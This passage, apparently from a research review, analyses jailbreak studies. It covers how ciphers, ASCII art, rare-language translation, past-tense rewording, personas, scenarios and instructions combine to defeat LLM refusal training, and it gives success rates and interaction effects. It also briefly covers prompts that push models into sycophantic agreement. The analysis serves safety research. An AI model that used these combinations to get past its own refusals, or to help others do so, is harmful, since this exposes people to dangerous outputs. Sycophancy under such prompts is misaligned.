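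Tuning can also bias an ablation. Designers normally refine a prompt with all its parts in place, so removing one may make the remaining text work badly, even if an attacker could easily rewrite it to work without that part. The ablation then overstates how much a defender would gain by blocking the part. Tuning each reduced version as much as the full attack would make the comparison fairer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using separate judges to guide the attack and to score the final results, and repeating complete runs to see how much the rates vary.

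Independent replication would help too. The attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt had success rates from 16 points below to 20 points above the published ones. Their system made extra repairs when an attack fell more than 10 points short, but not when it exceeded the published rate, so some of the agreement comes from the repairs. These differences are for full attacks, but an 8-point fall like the one for BreakFun's innocent framing is small enough that another team might not reproduce it.

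Which jailbreak works best can depend on the random seed used in training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models for safety, starting from 75 pretraining runs on 25 sets of data. They then compared 91 jailbreak templates by how often the models failed to refuse. Models with the same pretraining data and safety training but different pretraining seeds had the same best template in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% for models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for safety training.

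Which template ranks first can easily change when several are nearly equal, and the overall pattern of vulnerability was still fairly similar between pretraining runs (a correlation of 0.81). Chang and colleagues also compared whole templates. Their models had about a billion parameters, and larger models may behave more consistently. But an ablation on one model can't establish that a part matters for models in general, or even for another model trained in the same way. Testing several models and publishing the results for each would at least show how far the finding extends. An average over Llama and Qwen2 would have hidden that the demonstrations were indispensable on one and replaceable on the other.

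## Testing whether encodings and translation cause the failure

A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request by encoding or translating it usually also contains a role, some demonstrations or instructions for decoding. Any of these, or the disguise itself, might be what gets the request past safety training. The most direct check is to put the request back into plain language and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

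### CipherChat and SelfCipher

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, ran this check while pursuing a different idea. Their attack, CipherChat, gives the model the role of a cipher expert, explains the cipher, shows three enciphered demonstrations of unsafe answers and then enciphers the request. They also tested SelfCipher, a version that mentions a cipher but keeps the role text, demonstrations, request and answer in ordinary language.

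GPT-4 gave no unsafe answers to 199 English requests about crime when they were sent without a cipher or demonstrations. When the prompt added only the unsafe demonstrations, 1.0% of answers were unsafe. The rate was 73.4% with the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter along the alphabet, and 70.9% with SelfCipher, only five fewer unsafe answers.

If the study had stopped there, the cipher would look like decoration. But Yuan and colleagues also removed the role text and changed the demonstrations. (ASCII here means writing each character as its standard numeric code, and a dash marks versions that produced hardly any valid answers.)

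| Rest of the prompt | No encoding | Morse | Caesar | ASCII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and unsafe demonstrations | 70.9% | 55.3% | 73.4% | 68.3% |
| Unsafe demonstrations only | 1.0% | 60.8% | 52.8% | 57.8% |
| Role and harmless demonstrations | 1.0% | 39.7% | 25.6% | 2.0% |
| Role only | 3.0% | – | – | 6.5% |

The Caesar cipher adds 2.5 percentage points with the role and 51.8 without it. The interaction is 73.4 − 70.9 − 52.8 + 1.0 = −49.3 points, and it is also strongly negative when measured using ratios of rates or odds. The role and the cipher are therefore largely redundant, since either is enough to make the unsafe demonstrations work.

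The role and the demonstrations depend on each other. With prompts in plain English, the role alone gives 3.0%, the demonstrations alone give 1.0% and the two together give 70.9%, an interaction of about 67 points.

When the demonstrations are harmless, the model has nothing unsafe to copy. In that case, Caesar adds about 25 points and Morse about 39, but ASCII adds only one. So some encodings have their own effect, at least when the role is present.

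The columns differ in slightly more than the encoding, because the role text for a real cipher also names and explains the cipher. The pattern changed with the language. In Chinese, GPT-4 could read two of the encodings almost perfectly, but without the role it gave unsafe answers only 2.5% of the time with one and 0% with the other.

### Is there a "secret cipher"?

Yuan and colleagues suggest that SelfCipher works because language models have a secret cipher of their own, which the role text evokes. When they replaced the mention of a cipher in the role text with "English", the rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. The equivalent change in Chinese lowered it from 53.3% to 9.6%. They also found that GPT-4 could exchange cipher-like strings with the user under the SelfCipher prompt.

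The replacement is a good control because it changes nothing else in the role text. It shows that the role has to suggest something other than ordinary language. But it is weak evidence for a hidden code. SelfCipher's requests and answers are readable English, so a secret cipher would have nothing to encode. An invented name also worked in place of "cipher", although the paper shows this for only one request. And a model that answers gibberish with gibberish may only be continuing a pattern.

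The simpler explanation is that the role text presents the conversation as unusual and the demonstrations show the model how to behave. Yuan and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that safety training mostly covers natural language, so telling a model it is using something else may be enough to make that training fail. Testing the same demonstrations with a role that implied some other unusual setting would help to show whether the failure depends on the idea of a cipher specifically.

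### What an encoding needs in order to work

Under mismatched generalization, an encoding works only if the model can read it and refusal training doesn't cover it. Roughly,

rate of harmful answers = share of requests the model can read × share of those it answers harmfully

To check the reading part, Yuan and colleagues had people judge whether 50 answers per cipher were natural and relevant to the request. (Atbash reverses the alphabet.)

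| Encoding | Valid answers, GPT-3.5 | Valid answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Atbash | 0% | 24% |
| Morse | 0% | 86% |
| Caesar | 0% | 94% |
| ASCII | 48% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 was therefore immune to the Caesar cipher only because it couldn't use the cipher. With ASCII, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 37.2% of requests and GPT-4 to 68.3%. Among valid answers, the unsafe rates were about 78% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for GPT-4, so the whole gap may come from GPT-3.5 being worse at reading ASCII. Poorer reading can't explain the gap on SelfCipher, where almost all of both models' answers were valid and the unsafe rates were 38.2% for GPT-3.5 and 70.9% for GPT-4.

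Tests with harmless requests gave similar results on the models' ability to read ciphers. GPT-4 answered 84% of these requests correctly in the Caesar cipher, and GPT-3.5 answered none. Ciphers with a random, invented alphabet failed even with more than ten demonstrations, which suggests that a model can use a cipher only if similar ciphers appeared in its pretraining data.

A model's ability to read an encoded prompt isn't enough to make its safety training fail. Claude 2 gave valid answers to 96% of the ASCII prompts and unsafe answers to none. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reports a similar result for Base64. A few months after Wei and colleagues' tests, a newer version of GPT-4 refused 99.6% of the harmful requests encoded this way. Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards against Base64 prompts.

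### Why ASCII-art attacks work

ArtPrompt, a 2024 attack, replaces a sensitive word with a picture of the word made of text characters and tells the model how to decode it. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to models interpreting text by meaning rather than as shapes on a page. In *The TIP of the Iceberg*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) saw a contradiction in this explanation, because the model recovered the hidden word once the prompt guided it through the decoding. They asked whether other decoding tasks would work as well.

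ArtPrompt, which hides a word in ASCII art, succeeded 27 to 30% of the time on GPT-4o and three Llama models. Attacks that hid the word with a phonetic alphabet, Base64 or a piece of code worked better, succeeding 45 to 91% of the time. So the ASCII art isn't essential, and it may even make the attack less effective if models find it hard to read.

This doesn't establish that hiding the word causes the failure. The prompts also contained task instructions, and many attributed the answer to a fictional third party. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of decoding from that of these cues, and propose replacing the hidden word with random strings.

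Their results contain a partial test. They wrote each task at three levels of difficulty, and the easiest level gives away the solution. The rates below are averages over ten encodings for one request about counterfeit money, with the third-party framing.

| Model | No hint | Some guidance | Solution given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.5% | 5.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16.0% | 13.0% | 40.3% |
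| Mistral Nemo | 32.7% | 65.2% | 79.1% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 24.0% | 32.9% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6% | 74.9% | 80.9% |

On GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, the attack stopped working once the word was visible, as expected if disguising the word caused the failure. On the other four models, the attack worked better with the word visible. Concealment can't explain their failures, so the framing or the task itself is a likelier cause. Revealing the word presumably helped the weaker models follow the prompt. The test used only one request, which is too few to say how general these results are.

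### Translation into rare languages

Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. Their main result, a 79% success rate, counts a request as successful if it worked in any of four rare languages, so translation gets four attempts at each request. Each language had a lower success rate on its own, for reasons that varied by language.

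| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear | Engaged, as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% | 1% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% | 86% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% | 47% |

GPT-4 hardly ever refused in Hmong, but two thirds of its answers were unclear. Often it just identified the language or translated the request into English. The machine translation may have caused some of these unclear answers. GPT-4 engaged with less than 15% of requests in more widely used languages, and it engaged with fewer in Italian than in English.

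"Engaged" is also a generous standard, as Souly and colleagues' failed replication of the Scots Gaelic result showed.

### Separating the language from what is added to it

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of language. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages, and the researchers sent every version with and without a popular English jailbreak prompt that combined role play with explicit instructions.

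| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Other languages (average) | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| English with the jailbreak prompt | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| Other languages with the jailbreak prompt | 80.9% | 40.7% |

Translation adds 5 to 12.5 percentage points to the rate of unsafe answers, while the jailbreak prompt adds 27 to 71. Whether the two reinforce each other on GPT-4 depends on the scale used. Together they add about 7.5 points more than the sum of their separate effects, but the interaction odds ratio is about 0.26, which means they raise the odds by less than their separate effects would predict. Rarer languages drew unsafe answers about three times as often as common ones without the jailbreak prompt, but not much more often with it.

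In *Obscure but Effective*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) started with jailbreak prompts in Classical Chinese and added other components one at a time. On 50 requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Classical Chinese alone succeeded 18% of the time. Adding framing strategies such as roles and contexts raised this to 60%, and an automated search for the best combination raised it to 100%.

The split of 18 points for the language, 42 for the framing and 40 for the search depends on the order of the steps. The ablation has no version with the framing in modern Chinese or English, so it can't show how much the language adds to the full attack. The strategies also include metaphor and style of expression, which are partly features of Classical Chinese. The search can try several prompts per request, so some of the last 40 points may come from extra attempts.

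Xu's dialect experiment made this comparison on other models. Similar strategies worked about as well in Mandarin or English as in Classical Chinese, so Classical Chinese may be unnecessary if the prompt already uses the framing.

### Changing only the tense

Rewording a request in the past tense doesn't hide its content, and any model can read the result, so it tests what refusal training covers more cleanly than encoding or translation does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. In a single attempt, GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the reworded ones. Over 20 attempts, it complied at least once with 88% of the reworded requests.

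Rewording requests in the past tense also turned commands into questions, so a future-tense version served as a control. With 20 attempts per request, the attack success rates for past and future tense were 88% and 61% on GPT-4o, and 53% and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's failures therefore depended heavily on the past tense, while much of the effect on GPT-4o came from features that both rewordings share.

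These rates depend on the judge: with a stricter one, the past-tense success rate for Claude was 25% rather than 53%. A model can also answer in general terms when asked how people once did something, and OpenAI's o1 models often gave less specific information even when the judge counted the attack as a success.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests, and tested it on requests that weren't in the training data.

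| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense success rate | Refusals of harmless borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is some of the best evidence that missing training coverage causes the failure, because adding the coverage removed the failure. Part of the improvement came from the model refusing more requests of all kinds, but the 2% mixture cut the attack success rate by 50 percentage points while barely increasing refusals of harmless requests. Fine-tuning on the same number of present-tense refusals would have shown whether the past-tense examples were necessary.

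The model may still recognise the harm in a past-tense request. The o1 models often noted in their reasoning that the request might be harmful, then answered it as a historical question. *ASGuard* (2025) reports that certain attention heads (subunits of an attention module) in Llama 3.1 respond differently to past and present tense. It interprets the jailbreak as a failure to activate refusal rather than a failure to recognise harm.

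### Does refusal work the same way in every language?

Translation might work because a model handles refusal separately in each language and never learned it in some of them. Or there might be one shared mechanism that some languages fail to trigger. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this with the refusal direction, which they calculated separately for each language:

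refusal direction = average vector for harmful requests − average vector for harmless requests

Each refusal direction is a vector from the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. Removing the English direction from a model made it comply with most harmful requests in all 14 languages tested. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had nearly the same effect. This strongly supports a shared refusal mechanism, at least among languages in which the model normally refuses.

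Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to harmful and harmless requests lying closer together inside the model in other languages than in English. This is plausible, but their measure of separation doesn't match the failure rates well. On Llama 3.1 8B, separation was 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba, but the model complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba.

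Yoruba was the only language in which all three models often failed. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added tests in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Compliance | After removing the English direction | After adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

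Adding the direction is the more informative test here, because compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already near its maximum. Adding it made the model refuse about half the requests it would otherwise have answered. So the model can refuse in these languages, but the translated request often doesn't trigger a refusal. The effect was much weaker than in Belarusian, so the languages may share only part of the mechanism.

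Ivanova concludes that directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any language. That seems right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. Weak directions are unsurprising in languages where a model hardly ever refuses, because the averages for harmful and harmless prompts then differ little in refusal.

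Both studies count every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, including nonsense in a rare language. In Belarusian, 24% of the original answers were not refusals, but only 16% met Ivanova's separate measure of attack success.

### How far newer models have closed the gaps

Translation alone now jailbreaks commercial models much less often. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, with 47 requests in four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language clearly affected how often answers were nonsensical or irrelevant, but not how often they were harmful.

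The improvement is smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their results with a rate of 83.5% for Swahili on GPT-3.5 in Deng and colleagues' tests, but translation alone can't have produced that figure. Without the jailbreak prompt, the three rarest languages, including Swahili, averaged 14.9% on that model. Bengali, another of the three, had 28.3%, so Swahili had at most 16.5%. The 83.5% almost certainly includes the effect of the jailbreak prompt, which the comparison wrongly attributes to translation.

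Longer conversations were far more effective than translation. When Marx and Dunaiski replayed conversations that had previously worked as jailbreaks, the models gave harmful answers 53 to 84% of the time even in English. Native speakers who corrected the translations and adapted to the model's replies raised the rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu by about 12 percentage points. Human testers also raised the English rate by 15 points, where no translation was needed, so their ability to adapt may explain most of the gain in the other two languages, although Marx and Dunaiski take that gain as evidence that translation quality is critical.

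Open-weight models may lag behind, since Qwen2.5-14B still failed badly in Bashkir and Tajik. The past-tense attack was not tested on models released after 2024. One of the newest models tested, o1-preview, complied with 78% of requests at least once in 20 attempts.

As models become more capable, they lose a protection against encoded attacks, because they have to refuse requests that weaker models would have garbled. The newest results don't show how well safety training teaches them to refuse these requests. Fang and colleagues' attacks on GPT-5.1 combine disguises with other components, and filters may partly explain why Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist FAR.AI's toolkit.

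## Factorial experiments: testing the parts in combination

A factorial experiment that includes every combination of a jailbreak's parts measures all the effects and interactions defined earlier. But each extra part doubles the number of prompts needed, so researchers usually have to limit the parts or the combinations they test. Bugnot and colleagues tested 12 techniques but only in pairs, while Chowdhury and colleagues tested every combination of just three parts of role-play prompts.

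### Twelve techniques in pairs

The 12 techniques include translation, encryption, role play, fictional framing, demonstrations and false claims about what is ethical. A language model applied each technique by rewriting the request. For a pair, it then rewrote the result using the second technique. The order could therefore matter, so there were 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs.

Bugnot and colleagues tried every pair on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. They tested three models that are now old, DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They avoided models with stronger guardrails, which might have blocked the weaker techniques every time and left nothing to compare. They counted an answer as a success only if one automated check flagged it as unsafe and another confirmed that it served the original request.

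Fictional framing alone succeeded 63.1% of the time on DeepSeek, 69.9% on GPT-3.5 and 46.6% on GPT-4. The other techniques succeeded less than 20% of the time, except translation on GPT-3.5, which succeeded 24.4% of the time.

A pair of techniques then had to pass two tests. The first, persistence (the completeness check mentioned earlier), required both techniques to be recognisable in the final prompt. Bugnot and colleagues checked this with a language-model classifier for each technique, and the classifiers agreed with human labels about 92% of the time on 266 test prompts. The second, validity, required the pair to succeed more often than either technique alone.

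For many pairs, the rewritten prompts often did not keep both techniques. Obfuscation, which scatters stray symbols through the text, rarely survived a second rewriting. In the DeepSeek runs, both techniques survived in only 134 of 520 prompts for the median pair. Bugnot and colleagues dropped every pair below each model's median and calculated the success rates of the rest using only the prompts that kept both techniques.

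Depending on the model, 5 to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests. None improved the success rate on all three models. Adding fictional framing to a weak technique often raised the success rate a lot, but the pair still did worse than fictional framing alone. Comparing the pair only with the weak technique would have made this look like synergy.

### How much the pair results show

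A pair can succeed more often than either part alone without a positive interaction. On DeepSeek, false ethical claims succeeded 16.3% of the time and fallacious arguments 14.4%. If plain requests almost never succeed, the two effects would add up to about 31%, yet a pair that reached only 17% would still pass the validity test.

A pair can have a positive interaction without beating both of its parts only if one of the techniques does worse than the plain request. Positive interactions are therefore probably even rarer among the retained pairs than the 5 to 14% suggests. The published rates don't include one for plain requests, which is needed to calculate the interactions exactly. Jailbreaks do sometimes do worse than plain requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), they lowered the share of unsafe answers to requests for sexual content from 20.3% to 17.7%.

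Calculating a pair's success rate only on requests where both techniques survived can also bias the comparison, because the solo rates cover all 520 requests. Suppose a technique succeeds on 30% of short requests and 10% of long ones, for an average of 20%. A second technique has no effect on the target model, but the two survive together only in short requests. The pair's success rate is then 30%, so it appears synergistic. Recalculating the solo rates on the same requests as the pair would remove this bias.

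Bugnot and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals, and they count any increase over the better technique, however small. If a technique and a pair both had a true success rate of 10%, and the pair had 134 usable prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.9 points, and the pair would score higher by chance nearly half the time. About 66 pairs remained after the median filter, so if all of them had the same true success rate as their better technique, around 33 would pass by chance. At most 18 passed, which suggests that many pairs are worse than their better technique. But this gives little reason to trust that any particular pair that passed is a real improvement.

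The lack of a pair that worked on all three models is hard to interpret for the same reason. If passing on one model were independent of passing on another, the expected number of pairs passing on all three would be well below one. Real but model-specific synergies would give this result, and so would luck. The pattern for adding demonstrations after false ethical claims, fallacious arguments or translation looks more solid, since it appears among the successes on both DeepSeek and GPT-3.5, though not on GPT-4.

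Bugnot and colleagues conclude that safety-trained models are broadly resilient to simple two-step combinations, but this may overstate their resilience. A second rewriting can blur the request, and an answer that no longer serves the original request counts as a failed attack. Some of the apparent interference may therefore have arisen during rewriting, before the target model received the prompt.

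### Eight versions of a role-play prompt

An experimenter can avoid this problem by testing parts that don't change the request, which can be added or removed without rewriting anything else. Timm and colleagues call such parts augmentations, and their examples include personas and invented demonstrations.

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each of four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions that set the task, some rules and the form of the answer. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, another public test set, and on the harmless counterparts of those requests.

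The targets were four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Automated judges sorted the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and a third group that includes safe discussion, irrelevant text and fragments. The rates below are averages over the first three models, both sets of requests and all four prompts.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
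|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Each part alone raises harmful compliance only a little, but any two together bring it to at least 50%. Their separate effects add up to about 22 points, while the full prompt adds 66. For example, the interaction between the scenario and the instructions without the persona, calculated from the table, is 65.8 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9 = 34.0 points.

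| Interaction in harmful compliance, in points | Without the remaining part | With the remaining part |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario and instructions | +34.0 | −3.5 |
| Persona and scenario | +27.4 | −10.1 |
| Persona and instructions | +20.7 | −16.8 |

Each pair of parts is strongly synergistic when the third part is absent and slightly or moderately redundant when it is present. Adding the third part lowers the interaction by 37.5 points in every row, which is the size of the three-way interaction. The simplest explanation is that any two parts are usually enough to make these models comply, which leaves less room for the third to raise compliance.

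The interaction also reverses direction when measured as an odds ratio instead of in percentage points. The interaction odds ratios are above 1 without the remaining part (3.6, 3.2 and 2.2) and below 1 with it (0.8, 0.7 and 0.5).

An ordinary ablation of the full prompt would have missed most of this. Removing the persona lowers harmful compliance by 14.4 points, removing the scenario by 29.3, and removing the instructions by 29.7. From these figures alone, each part would seem to have a moderate effect, with the persona mattering least. An ablation would not show that the persona adds 31.2 points when the scenario is present without the instructions, but only 3.7 to a plain request.

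Including Qwen3 in the averages doesn't change the general pattern. Across all four models, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7, and adding the persona to the two combined raised it by 12.4. The interaction between scenario and instructions was 35.0 points without the persona and −9.2 with it.

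Both sets of averages weight each model equally, so Qwen3's own results can be estimated from them. Adding the instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by about 75 points on Qwen3, compared with an average of 46.5 on the other three models. Qwen3's answers could be up to 512 tokens long, compared with 256 for the other models, which may have given it more room to supply harmful detail.

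### Fewer refusals and more harmful answers

The largest interaction depends on the outcome measured. The scenario and the instructions reinforce each other most in raising harmful compliance, but the persona and the scenario do so most in lowering refusals. Together, the persona and the scenario lower the refusal rate by 35.7 points more than the sum of their separate effects, compared with 26.9 points for the scenario and the instructions.

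In the table, the persona with the scenario and the scenario with the instructions have almost identical refusal rates, 23.6% and 23.7%. But harmful compliance is 50.5% for the first and 65.8% for the second, because the version without instructions produces many more answers that neither refuse nor help. The instructions specify the content and form of the answer, so they probably affect what the model writes when it doesn't refuse.

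Chowdhury and colleagues later ran some of the combinations on 258 other AdvBench requests and their harmless counterparts, using two of the four role-play prompts. When the scenario and the instructions surrounded a harmless request, the judge still labelled 32 to 43% of the answers as harmful, depending on the model. These prompts are about attacks and military operations, so they may draw harmful material from a model even when nobody has asked for it, and the scores may partly reflect this.

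Nobody checked the counterparts independently, so some may not have been entirely harmless. Even so, harmful compliance in the main experiment probably includes some material that came from the surrounding text and had little to do with the request. Subtracting the rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones in each of the eight combinations would give a better estimate of how much each part makes the model comply with the request itself.

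### How certain the role-play results are

The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated how far the results could move in the worst case, if every answer marked "uncertain" or "other" were mislabeled.

| Result across four models, in points | Estimate | Range with the worst possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the scenario to the instructions | +38.4 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
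| Adding the instructions to the scenario | +53.7 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Adding the persona to both | +12.4 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Scenario–instructions interaction, no persona | +35.0 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| Scenario–instructions interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

Labeling errors are very unlikely to fall in a pattern this unfavorable. But the 95% interval for the 35-point interaction, 32.9 to 37.0, is too narrow because it doesn't account for labeling errors. The large effects of the scenario and the instructions hold even if the errors do follow that pattern. The synergy between them is likely real, and the redundancy once the persona is present is less certain.

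The persona's effect in the full prompt is the least reliable of the main results. In the later runs on 258 requests, which used a different judge, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 10 to 14 points on Gemma but lowered it by 4 to 12 points on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. On Llama, it raised the rate by 10.5 points with one role-play prompt and lowered it by 1.6 with the other. The Qwen models were already complying more than 92% of the time, which left little room for an increase but doesn't explain the decrease. Averaged over these eight cases, the persona's effect was very close to zero.

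The parts also overlap somewhat. The closing instructions include a cue for the start of the answer, which may have its own effect. In at least one prompt, the instructions still refer to a simulation after the scenario is removed. They may therefore retain some of the scenario's effect, but they may also make less sense without it, which would reduce their effect when tested alone and make the interaction look larger.

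Before the factorial experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues compared plain requests with complete role-play prompts. The models refused between 41.0 and 99.4% of the plain requests, depending on the model and test set, and between 0 and 10.4% of the role-play prompts. But on Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain requests came with a standard system message and the role-play prompts did not, so those results combine the effects of adding role play and removing the message. In the factorial experiment, the researchers kept the system message the same in all eight versions.

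Another solution is to make the system's instructions one of the factors. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) does this in a study of prompts that manipulate a model into agreeing with the user when it should correct them. The experiment crosses two system objectives, one favouring truth and one favouring the user's preferences, with four manipulative devices, each present or absent. The resulting 2 × 2⁴ = 32 conditions can show whether a device works only under one of the objectives.

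Gemma is a useful check on the simple comparison because it doesn't accept system messages, so it received requests in the same plain form in both experiments. Its measured refusal rate on AdvBench was 52.7% in the simple comparison and 98.8% in the factorial experiment. The difference almost certainly comes from the scoring, since the simple comparison identified refusals by matching phrases and the factorial experiment used a language model as the judge. The factorial experiment used only about half of the same requests, but that can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

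All four target models are small by current standards, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Role play still seems to matter on a wider range of systems. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, attacks based on role play and templates and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format had the highest average success rates. Whether the parts of these attacks interact the same way on larger models is unknown.

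### Personas combined with other attacks

A persona can remove refusals without producing many more harmful answers. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to find personas that lowered refusal rates, then placed the best one in the system prompt. On AdvBench, GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but its rate of harmful answers rose only from 3.7% to 4.4%, as the model mostly switched from refusing to evading.

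The persona was much more effective when combined with other attacks. Zhang and colleagues report that their personas cut refusal rates by 50 to 70% across several models and raised the success rates of existing attacks by 10 to 20%. They tested the plain request, the persona alone, each attack alone and each attack with the persona, so readers can calculate the interactions from the success rates.

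| Attack added to the persona | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting | +19.8 | +2.9 | +15.9 | +2.2 |
| Transliterated Arabic | +25.4 | +1.1 | +23.4 | +9.7 |
| Arabic in chat spelling | +27.2 | −0.8 | +25.3 | +5.9 |
| Automatically generated templates | +15.0 | +8.9 | +3.7 | −10.2 |

On AdvBench, the persona adds less than one point by itself, so nearly all of its benefit to an attacker comes from interactions with other components. On TrustLLM, most of the interactions are small. One likely reason is that the TrustLLM prompts are already jailbreaks, while the AdvBench requests are plain. The TrustLLM baseline therefore already includes other components, and the role-play results suggest that adding another to them can be redundant.

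The evidence for synergy also depends on how the answers are scored. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer was harmful, yes or no, and rate its harmfulness from 1 to 5. With GPT-4o-mini as the target on AdvBench, adding the persona to persuasive rewriting raised the success rate from 48.1% to 68.1%, but average harmfulness only rose from 3.10 to 3.13. The two kinds of Arabic spelling showed the same pattern. On GPT-4o, average harmfulness rose clearly for the Arabic attacks, from about 1.7 to 2.2, but fell slightly for persuasive rewriting.

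Some of the success rates are also hard to reconcile with the refusal rates. When GPT-4o-mini received the TrustLLM prompts with automatically generated templates, a classifier found refusals in 92.8% of the answers and the judge found harmful content in 47.9%. At least 40.7% of the answers must therefore have been scored as both refusing and harmful. Zhang and colleagues did see answers that began with a refusal and then supplied harmful content, but the average harmfulness of these answers was only 1.59, so it seems more likely that one of the automated scorers was often wrong.

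How well a persona combines with other attacks can depend on how the researchers chose it. When Zhang and colleagues searched for personas that raised the success rate directly, the best one reached 45.1% alone on GPT-4o-mini with TrustLLM, compared with 28.8% for the persona chosen to lower refusals. Combining the higher-scoring persona with persuasive rewriting gave 43.7%, slightly less than either part alone. The interaction was −23.0 points, compared with +2.9 for the persona chosen to lower refusals.

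Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search for direct success produced a persona too specialised to help other attacks, while the search for fewer refusals produced one that weakened the model's defences more generally. The first persona and the persuasive rewriting may also make the model comply with largely the same requests, so that using both gains nothing. Comparing the requests each succeeds on would help decide between these explanations. The study used only one selected persona in each comparison, so it can't show which result is more typical.

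How much a persona lowers refusals on its own doesn't always predict how much it will help another attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried a persona from GPT-4o-mini on Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered refusals of plain AdvBench requests only from 99.6% to 87.5%. But it raised the success rate of persuasive rewriting from 49.3% to 80.5%, an interaction of 30.2 points.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) separately tests two ways a persona might affect attacks that use optimised suffixes. Giving the target model a persona strongly affected how vulnerable it was, but using information about that persona in the search for a suffix made no further difference. The second result is limited because the search found exactly the same suffix with and without this information in 79.6% of cases, so the prompts being compared were usually identical.

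### A compound attack with missing combinations

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, argue that a model that resists several techniques separately can fail when they are combined. They tested GPT-OSS 20B with an attack that contrasts good and bad examples, assigns an expert persona and asks the model to assess its own answer. They scored the attack by how many of seven harm categories it succeeded in.

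| Parts present | Successful categories, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 |
| Contrast and persona | 2 |
| Persona and self-assessment | 3 |
| Contrast and self-assessment | 5 |
| All three | 5 |

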